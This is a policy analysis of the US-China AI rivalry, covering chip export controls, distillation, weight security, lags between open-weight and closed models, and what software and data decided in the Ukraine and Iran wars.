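The rule's effect will depend on enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement, together with a halt to smuggling and to H200 sales, would raise the American advantage in compute in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. By 2030 it could be between fivefold and seventeenfold, depending on how fast Chinese chip production grows. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the advantage would peak at sevenfold in 2027 and fall to between three-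 and fivefold by 2030.

Each additional chip denied to China adds less to the American advantage. If the compute behind each side's best model differed by the same ratio as the overall gap, and the American model scored 80 percent, the equation from Mertens and colleagues would put the Chinese model at 68 percent with a sixfold gap and 63 percent with a twelvefold gap.

### Staying ahead and reaching a threshold

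Much of the disagreement about chips comes from confusing the goal of having better AI than a rival with the goal of having AI that is good enough for a particular military task. Chips matter far more for the first goal, because the side with more compute can usually get more from the same published algorithms.

For the second goal, time favors the state with fewer chips. If algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a fixed level of performance by 2.5-fold a year, a developer with 7 percent of its rival's compute could reach the rival's present level in a little under three years without buying another chip. Better data or a stronger teacher model could shorten that time. The rival would probably have advanced further by then, but that would not reassure a state that feared the developer reaching the original level.

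A model that recognizes vehicles in photographs only needs to be accurate enough to guide a strike, and a rival's much larger model doesn't make it less accurate. Finding software flaws, however, is competitive from the start, because a defender with more chips can search its own software first and fix the flaws it finds.

When an army learns that the enemy's drones can recognize its vehicles, it will disguise them, and the drones' current model may no longer be good enough. The enemy then has to collect new photographs and retrain the model. If the model is small, a few hundred chips may be enough, and the main limit becomes how quickly soldiers can photograph the disguised vehicles.

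## How long does a lead in models last?

Even a state with the chips to build the best AI may not stay ahead for long. In Jervis's terms, a state can let a rival go first if the rival can't exploit its lead before the state catches up. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly three to seven months behind the best models on sale, depending on the measure. Leads in major weapons have usually lasted years, but a lead of a few months may be enough for some kinds of attack.

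### How rivals catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to read what the leading laboratory publishes. When a laboratory announces a result and describes its method, at least in outline, rivals work out the missing details by experiment and train their own version. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some with several times less training compute. Even an announcement with few details helps rivals by showing them that an approach works.

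Even a rival that understood the method on the first day might need three months to train a model, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI also notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.AI) spend much more on computing power for experiments than for final training runs. This suggests that they can't learn everything they need by copying.

Published papers leave out many failed experiments. Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of those failures with them, so their new employers can avoid repeating them. But researchers move in both directions. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. Staff movement may therefore do more to protect the American lead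 than to shorten it.

A developer can also give its model away by posting the weights, after which it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The recipients still don't learn how to build the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Since the companies with the strongest models mostly keep them closed, open-weight releases raise the level that every other state can reach more than they help rivals overtake the leader.

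Distillation requires only access to a stronger model, the "teacher." Developers collect questions, have the teacher answer them, discard the poor answers and train their own "student" model on the rest. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes this project and several like it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

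Some abilities are easier to copy this way than others. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97 percent on a mathematics test and 72 percent on a PhD-level science test. A model with only 1.5 billion weights, trained on R1's answers, still scored 84 percent in mathematics but just 34 percent in science, where random guessing would score about 25 percent. So a state that wants one narrow skill can copy it cheaply, and many military tasks are narrow. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had already trained defense systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

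### The dispute over distillation

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an "industrial scale." They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it greatly shortened development. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of acquiring the distilled data.

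Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But its list of the distilled models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The accusation could still be true, but the list is poor evidence of how much the original R1 relied on American models.

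China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms. The American agencies also accept that distillation is legitimate in AI research, but they object to its scale and to companies evading limits on access. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

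It is also unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits the second account. The agencies say Moonshot trained it partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but rented Nvidia chips were reportedly decisive.

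A rough calculation shows how both sides could be right. Sastry and colleagues' figures imply that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew about 4.5-fold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues put the yearly saving from better algorithms at about 2.5-fold. Together, these would advance the frontier about 11-fold a year. A developer with equally good methods but a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 11 months behind. A four-month lag implies a gap of only about 2.2-fold, so something has made up for the remaining factor of 4.5.

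Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer match broad frontier abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. If the saving is fourfold, distillation accounts for nearly all the catching up. If it is twofold, the developers' own engineering and the other channels have contributed about as much as distillation. There isn't enough evidence to choose between these figures.

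Distillation is also better for following a leader than for passing one. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

### Stealing the weights

Theft could erase a lead in one model, but the thief would have to steal again when the next model appeared. A spy or a disloyal employee would have to reach the place where a company keeps the weights, get a copy out unnoticed and deliver it to someone with enough chips to run the model. Weights can spread quickly once they leave a company's control. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online.

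*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, lists 38 kinds of attack and defines five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would take years and require help from governments.

Some developers have since tightened their security. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve certain kinds of access and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. These limits work because model weights are large files. A model with 750 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 750 gigabytes. Copying it out at one megabyte per second would take almost nine days, which gives the company time to notice. But Anthropic's standard did not cover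 theft by state programs that specifically targeted the company, which is the kind of theft that matters most to the security dilemma.

The September 2026 advisory concentrates on distillation. It recommends that companies watch for unusual accounts, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another. A company can also make distillation much harder by withholding its best model from the public, but this gives a foreign intelligence service a stronger reason to steal the weights.

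### Three months or seven

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by taking its score on a general index of AI ability and finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. It grows by a day each day and falls when someone releases a better open-weight model.

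The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had not yet been released, so timing may explain part of the difference from Raschka's figure.

The measured lead also depends on the kind of test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the earlier GLM-5.2 with older closed models. On short tests of particular skills, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it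 rests on fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

Open-weight models also seem to do better on tests that their developers can see. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that they lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may tune their models to familiar tests, and Epoch AI warns that this is a particular risk with distilled models.

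The estimates don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, whereas AISI found that the cybersecurity lag, which was between six and ten months in 2025, had narrowed.

| Source | What the estimate compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
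| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Mozilla estimates that, at any given time, the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model could. If the closed model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, the open model would do the same on tasks that take about seven hours.

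None of these figures directly measures the gap between the United States and China. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, about three months further back than Kimi. Some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed.

Raschka points out that laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with private models. The true lag is the public lag plus the time the leader kept its model private, minus the time the follower kept its own private. Outsiders rarely know either of these times. If the public lag is 64 days, the true lag is 154 days if the leader kept its model private for 120 days and the follower for 30, but 34 days if the leader waited 30 days and the follower 60.

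### How long leads in weapons lasted

The United States tested and used the atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Publications and spying helped Soviet scientists catch up, as they help AI developers now. The US government published a general account of its bomb project within a week of Hiroshima. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied its design. The Soviet Union still had to build the reactors and plants that made the plutonium, much as someone who steals a model needs chips to run it.

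The Soviet Union also took much longer to match the American stockpile than to build its first bomb. The United States had about 170 bombs in 1949, and the Soviet stockpile did not overtake the American one until the late 1970s. A rival that copies a model within three months may likewise spend years trying to run as many instances of it as the leader.

Stealth aircraft gave the United States a much longer lead. Its first, the F-117, was ready for combat in 1983, and the F-22 fighter followed in 2005. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, 34 years after the F-117 and 12 years after the F-22. The manufacturing experience that the Gillis emphasize helps explain the gap. A lead of three to seven months in AI is very short by comparison, although AI improves much faster than aircraft do.

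The nuclear case also shows why a lead should not be judged by its length alone. The American monopoly lasted four years, but it did not stop Stalin from blockading Berlin in 1948. The Americans also did not know how long their lead would last. Three weeks after the Soviet test, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The loss of the monopoly strengthened the case for a hydrogen bomb, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered work on it to go ahead.

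### What a short lead does to a rivalry

A model that rivals can copy within months is a poor basis for lasting power. Suppose an army needs a year to build a new model into its planning, and its rival obtains an equivalent model after three months. The rival can start adopting its version nine months before the first army finishes. The better-organized side may then benefit first, as Horowitz and Scharre would expect.

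Cyberattacks leave less time, because an attacker can start using a new model almost at once. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that by September anyone could download a model with similarly strong abilities, Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but they cite a separate assessment by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, which found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

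In this case the lead gave defenders a head start of about five months. A government could have used the same months to find flaws and keep them secret for an attack, and its rivals would have had no way to know whether it was doing that or improving its defenses.

Fast copying also gives the leader a reason to hide its best models, since rivals can't distill a model they can't use. But hiding them makes the lead harder to estimate, and a cautious rival will assume that the leader is further ahead than its public models suggest. The leader also has to build the next model before the current one stops giving it an advantage, and the follower has to hurry to avoid falling further behind. Models could therefore drive a race even if neither side gained a lasting lead.

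### Whether AI research by AI could stretch the lead

Leads could become more valuable if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much the pace of algorithmic progress rises when existing algorithms become 1 percent better. Past discoveries affect the pace directly by making new ones easier or harder to find. Better algorithms also affect it indirectly by producing more capable AI, which then does more of the research. If the two effects add up to more than 1 percent, progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips, and if they add up to less, it slows down.

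Suppose the direct effect of a 1 percent improvement in algorithms is 0.5 percent. If the improvement also makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and each percent of capability speeds up research by 0.8 percent, the indirect effect is 0.4 percent. The total is 0.9 percent, so progress gradually slows. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, the indirect effect would rise to 0.8 percent and the total to 1.3 percent, enough for progress to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real total is still below that threshold, and shortages of data or human labor could weaken the effect.

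Faster progress would make a lead more valuable, though not necessarily longer. A follower that goes through the same stages three months later stays three months behind. If algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, a three-month lead makes the leader's algorithms about 1.26 times as efficient as the follower's. If they improved 100-fold a year, the same lead would make them more than three times as efficient.

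The lead, measured in months, could also grow if the leader had more chips to run AI systems that do research and kept its best models to itself. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the research gains from AI "maybe noticeable but not game-changing," and expected that to change within a few years. It also quoted Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

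Estimates of the public lag in general ability have fluctuated between about two and four months since October 2025, with little sign that the lead is growing. However, if AI research done by AI were lengthening the lead, the effect would probably appear first in models that the leading laboratories had not yet released.

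## What data and software decided in Ukraine and Iran

A lead of a few months matters only if better software wins battles, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran offer the most evidence on whether it does. In Ukraine, cheap image models made a drone several times more likely to hit its target, but so few drones carried them in 2024 that the number of drones mattered much more. In Iran, software helped the United States choose targets quickly, while Iranian missiles and drones used up American interceptors that will take years to replace.

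To help separate the effects of software from those of weapons, we can ask how each episode would have gone with worse software but the same weapons, and then with fewer weapons but the same software. These comparisons are hypothetical, so the answers are rough, and sometimes the evidence doesn't support one.

### How a drone hits its target after losing its radio link

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. A jammer defeats them by broadcasting noise on the frequencies that connect pilot and drone. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of about 200 to 300 meters, so the pilot tends to lose the connection just before the drone reaches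 its target.

Target lock, or "pixel-lock," uses an onboard model to guide the drone in those last seconds. The pilot flies to within sight of the target and marks it on the screen while the drone is still outside the jammer's range. As Grossman and Goldman explain, the drone then stores the patch of the image that contains the target, say a tank. In each later frame, the model scores every patch on how likely it is to show the same tank, and the drone's software uses the scores to choose the tank's new position and steer toward it.

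At 100 kilometers per hour, a drone crosses 300 meters in about 11 seconds, so the model only has to track one object for that long. The model can help even without jamming, because video may reach the pilot two to three seconds late, and a truck moving at 60 kilometers per hour travels 33 to 50 meters in that time.

Expensive weapons have had this ability since the 1970s, but the price has fallen. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a module with a camera and a small computer for around $50 to $100. Some larger drones carry Nvidia's Jetson Orin computers. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine runs models with only millions of weights on these machines, roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. They estimate that a Jetson Orin has about a fourteenth of the power of an H200, the chip that Washington argued over selling to China.

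So a state hardly needs advanced computing hardware for this job, but it needs a simple chip for every drone, and those chips can also run short. CSIS notes that China has banned the sale of key drone and microelectronic parts to Ukraine.

The pilot still picks the target. One developer says in Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that existing systems have only "task-level autonomy," such as tracking an object or guiding the final approach.

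### Better drones or more drones

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Destroying a target could then take one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the navigation modules, and not from a controlled trial. A hit also doesn't always destroy the target, because the software usually finds a tank but may miss its weak spot.

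Skilled pilots gain less from autonomous functions, since they already hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time. Much of the benefit goes to beginners, who can learn to use the functions in 30 minutes to a day. For an army short of people, the short training time may matter as much as the improved accuracy.

A small improvement in the hit rate is enough for the module to pay for itself. If a drone costs $500 and the module adds $100, the price rises by a fifth, so the purchase breaks even if the hit rate rises from 15 percent to 18. If the rate rises to 75 percent, the cost of each hit falls from about $3,300 to $800.

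Whether this changed the war depends on how many drones had the software. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI, about 0.5 percent of the total. The table shows what that implies under the simplifying assumptions that every drone attacks something, 15 percent hit without target lock, and 75 percent hit with it.

| Drones | Share with target lock | Hits |
|---|---|---|
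| 2 million | None | 300,000 |
| 2 million | 0.5 percent | 306,000 |
| 1 million | 0.5 percent | 153,000 |
| 2 million | Half | 900,000 |
| 1 million | Half | 450,000 |

With the same drones and no target lock, Ukraine would have lost about 2 percent of its hits in 2024. With the same software and half the drones, it would have lost half. The answer changes once the software is common. If half the drones have it, 1 million drones score more hits than 2 million did without it, and software really has replaced weapons. (The real totals were surely much lower, because many drones scout or carry supplies and many never reach the front.)

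Breaking Defense (2025) cites an estimate that Ukraine's military wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, about a million in all. The article calls this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power," which looks too high. If half of a fleet becomes four times as accurate, its hits rise 2.5-fold, so a twelvefold increase would also require nearly five times as many drones. Scharre wrote in June 2026 that many Ukrainian drones could now fly the last several hundred meters to their targets on their own, but he did not say what share.

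Scharre adds that drones have overtaken artillery as the main cause of Russian casualties. People flew nearly all the drones that Ukraine built in 2024, so AI does not explain most of that change. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that people steered by remote control. Ukrainian forces also still use artillery, sometimes wearing down a large target's defenses with small drones before destroying it with guns.

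The case for software is stronger at long range. A drone heading for a Russian refinery has to cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometers wide along the border. Some of Ukraine's long-range drones navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite images, along routes of more than 1,000 waypoints that avoid air defenses. Without that software, many would presumably get lost, no matter how many Ukraine launched. But people still do much of the work. Operators of the Lyutyi, a drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian refineries, mostly fly the final approach by hand. One operator said he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages before each mission.

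### Other ways to beat a jammer, or a better defense

Fiber-optic drones can counter jamming without target lock. They trail a thin cable back to the pilot, so there is no radio link to jam. An army with worse software could have bought these drones instead. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) report in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that SkyFall, a Ukrainian maker of fiber-optic drones, won the first phase of a Pentagon drone competition by a wide margin in March 2026.

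Russia has also found ways around jamming. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) describes a marked improvement in accuracy during 2026, which researchers attribute to modernized satellite equipment. Like Ukraine, Russia has gained from better technology and does not rely on mass alone.

Attackers can still counter a better defense effectively by sending more drones. By September 2026 Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, relays President Zelenskyy's statement that Russian documents show plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons for 2027. At the 55 percent rate, 45 of every 100 jet drones get through. If Russia sends 200 instead, Ukraine has to stop 77.5 percent to keep the number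 at 45, which is a large improvement to expect from software in a year.

### Ukraine's archive of the war

Ukraine's drones have also produced a huge video record of a modern war between two large armies, which no other country has. OCHI, a nonprofit system, gathers footage from more than 15,000 drone crews. By December 2024 it had collected 2 million hours of video since 2022, or 228 years' worth, according to Reuters' *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (2024). Eighteen months later, *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) gave the same figure of 228 years for a government portal growing by more than five terabytes a day. The portal may happen to hold as much video as OCHI did in 2024, or the 2026 figure may be an old number reused.

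The labeled part is far smaller. At about 30 frames per second, 2 million hours of video contain about 216 billion frames. The set that Ukraine is opening to British companies has 5 million, or about one for every 43,000 in an archive of that size. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, so not every frame needs a label, but someone has to sort out the useful ones and mark what they show. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press, in *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, that this and training are the slowest and most expensive parts of the work. In his experience, good data and labels matter far more than a good model.

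Other developers disagreed about how much data they need. A German company credited its results partly to training on "millions" of videos. The head of Vermeer, which makes drones that navigate by matching terrain, thought engineers given a "magical" dataset would first want to know what problem they were meant to solve. The task matters because a model that can spot a distant Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, may be little use for tracking a quadcopter at 200 meters.

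Some products work without the archive. One Ukrainian firm, ZIR System, trained its target-recognition software on public data, and the software can lock onto vehicles from a kilometer away. Many Ukrainian developers build on published image models. CSIS argues that encryption protects Ukraine's lead in software, since Russia can copy a drone's physical design within weeks but finds encrypted code much harder to copy. Encryption protects a particular product, but it doesn't stop Russian engineers from starting with the same published models.

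The Ukrainian defense ministry says that systems trained on its battlefield data analyze more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many targets both people and software missed. CSIS found in early 2025 that people still did most of the classifying and logging, while AI helped decide which videos they should review. With worse software, Ukraine would have needed more analysts or watched less of its footage. Nobody has published an estimate of how many fewer strikes it would have carried out.

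### The terms for sharing it

Ukraine started with its own industry, opening the Dataroom in January 2026. Ukrainian firms can train and test models in this secure system, which was built with the American software company Palantir (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). By June, more than 100 companies were using it, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН (2026, *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ*), and one aim was to get better at detecting and destroying Shahed-type drones.

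Ukraine then announced on March 12 that it would open its battlefield data to allies' AI models (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). In August, Britain became the first foreign partner in Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian defense ministry's AI training platform. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British defense companies may use the platform, provided the data never leave the protected system.

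Steckler and Winter-Levy think this condition is the clever part. If Ukraine handed over copies of the data, its partners would no longer need Ukraine. Because they have to use the platform instead, a partner that leaves loses access to the new footage that keeps coming from the war. One ministry center controls access and can withdraw it.

This arrangement doesn't fully contain the data or what can be learned from it. A partner presumably keeps the model it trains, which retains some of the information in the data. Some footage is also held elsewhere. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, an American startup, has added half a million hours of Ukrainian combat video to a library for training AI, equal to a quarter of the 2 million hours for which Ukraine's collection is known.

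### A thousand targets in a day

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026. Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven pools intelligence from many sources on one screen, and language models help analysts go through it and plan strikes. Scharre thinks this was probably the first significant use of language models in battle. American aircraft often received new targets while in the air.

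The total doesn't show how much slower the campaign would have been without the models. Planners can choose airfields, bases and headquarters months before a war, and older software could have handled such a list. Fast analysis should help most with mobile targets, such as missile launchers that come out of hiding for half an hour. No published figure separates fixed targets from mobile ones. US forces were also formidable before language models existed. In 2003 they took Baghdad in three weeks, though that was an invasion and against a different enemy.

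The effect of fewer weapons is easier to estimate. Striking almost any target takes at least one aircraft or missile. If the United States and Israel had started with half as many aircraft and missiles, they could have struck roughly half as many targets that day, however fast Maven produced targets. Better software might have ensured that they chose the more important half.

### The interceptors ran down

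Iran had nothing like the American AI industry, but it did serious damage with missiles and drones. Its missiles destroyed an E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft worth $300 million, leaving the US with 15 of them. They also struck five refueling aircraft and several ground radars.

The United States, Israel and the Gulf states shot down about 1,700 Iranian ballistic missiles and drones. This used up roughly half of the American stock of Patriot missiles and between 50 and 80 percent of the THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles. The table uses Scharre's prices for several interceptors to compare, in Jervis's terms, the cost of offsetting one dollar of the enemy's spending. Estimates of a Shahed's price range from $7,000 to $35,000. The table's figures hold only if each interceptor destroys one drone.

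| Interceptor | Price | Cost per dollar of a $35,000 drone | Cost per dollar of a $7,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | $114 | $571 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | $3.57 | $17.86 |
| Merops | $15,000 | $0.43 | $2.14 |

Only the Merops costs less than the drone it destroys, and only if the higher estimate of the drone's price is right. These ratios leave out the value of what the defender is protecting. Spending $4 million to save a $300 million aircraft makes sense as long as there are missiles left, so the size of the stockpile limited the defender more than cost did.

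Software could have stretched that stockpile by assigning the cheapest adequate interceptor to each threat and saving Patriots for ballistic missiles. But it can assign a Merops only if somebody has built one and put it in the right place. Worse software would have made the defenders waste more interceptors, but having half as many interceptors with the same software might have left them with none of some types, given how many they used. This is the clearest case in either war of production mattering more than models.

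The United States and its Gulf partners asked Ukraine for help against Shahed drones. Ukraine could offer thousands of cheap interceptor drones and years of experience with Shahed attacks, and it is hard to say which was worth more.

### The school in Minab

One American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

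Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

If old images were the cause, a more capable model could have made the same mistake unless it had newer data or a way to detect that its data were old. If officials ignored warnings, the failure was organizational. In either case, the software may still have contributed, because speed leaves people less time to check. Speed also produces more targets, which means more mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. If one target in 200 is a mistake, an army that strikes 200 targets a day makes one such mistake a day on average, and an army that strikes 1,000 makes five.

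Fewer weapons would have meant fewer strikes and so fewer chances for this kind of error. Whether slower software would have saved this school depends on who checked the target, when, and what they saw, which only the Pentagon's investigation is likely to establish.

### How quickly military data lose their value

Ukraine learned early that training data can quickly become useless. In 2022 a volunteer team called Avengers, which later joined the defense ministry, labeled footage from fixed cameras along major roads and used it to train models to recognize Russian vehicles. Then Russia retreated from northern Ukraine, and its columns mostly stopped using highways. The team had to start again with drone video, which showed the same vehicles from different angles, at different sizes and often in poor resolution.

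Developers keep retraining their models even when the front doesn't move, because the targets change as both armies use inflatable tanks, camouflage and anti-drone nets. According to CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*, the innovation cycle at the front takes months, or sometimes weeks. The team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that recognizes drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to record enough of a new type of drone, and then updates every station remotely.

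Suppose that a tenth of the enemy's equipment changes its appearance every month. After six months, 53 percent would still match the footage in the archive, and after a year 28 percent would. A stolen copy of the whole archive would be valuable, but less so every month. Ukraine's advantage is mainly its supply of new footage, and a ceasefire would cut off most of that supply.

An army that can't organize its data loses even the brief advantage that data gives. Analysts told Euromaidan Press that Russia was behind Ukraine in organizing data and had no equivalent of Delta, the system that puts Ukrainian reports and video on one map. Russia had relied on Western servers and couldn't save much of its footage, though China could probably sell it storage. The United States has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its warships generate about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, perhaps 30 times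 what Ukraine adds to its portal, and the navy keeps only a tiny share.

This supports the warning in CSET's 2020 paper *Messier than Oil*, which reviewed the obstacles to judging whether China or the United States had the advantage in military data. Unlike oil, drone footage becomes less useful with age, and footage from one place is not interchangeable with footage from another. Many people at the time nonetheless called data the new oil and assumed that China must have more of it because of its huge population and heavy surveillance.

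Some military data stay useful for years, such as Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset for recognizing radars and missile equipment on American and allied Aegis destroyers. A destroyer serves for decades, and its crew can't rearrange its radar panels to disguise it. But anyone with a camera can see those panels when the ship is in port, so other countries can build a similar dataset. Ukraine's footage is hard to duplicate, but it ages quickly. A lasting lead would require data that stay useful and that other countries can't duplicate. Recordings of a rival's submarines might qualify, if the rival didn't change the submarines.

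Recognizing a radar is also only the final step in attacking a destroyer. The attacker first has to find the ship at sea and get a missile past its defenses. With the same missiles but a worse model, the attacker might hit a less important part of the ship, while too few missiles might mean not hitting it at all, even with the same model. China has not fought a naval battle in which anyone could observe these effects.

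### What a war between great powers would change

Neither war pitted two great powers against each other. American and Israeli combat data come largely from overhead surveillance and from fighting weaker opponents. Ukraine's record of intense conventional fighting is closer to what the Pentagon worries about, but it mostly covers short-range land warfare. An FPV drone with a $100 module would be little help in a battle between fleets hundreds of kilometers apart.

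Combatants do learn from other wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars serve as testing grounds for military AI, and say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange what they learn. They also describe drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. So far, such groups have acquired human skill in using drones, not AI. This fits the view that organization and experience are harder to get than the technology.

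A great power could also attack the computing hardware behind an enemy's models. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) lists stealing the weights, poisoning the training data, blinding the sensors, and physically damaging data centers, cables and satellites. Ukraine has kept some of its cloud systems in other countries, where Russia could not bomb them without attacking those countries too. Two great powers at war might have no safe country in which to keep theirs.

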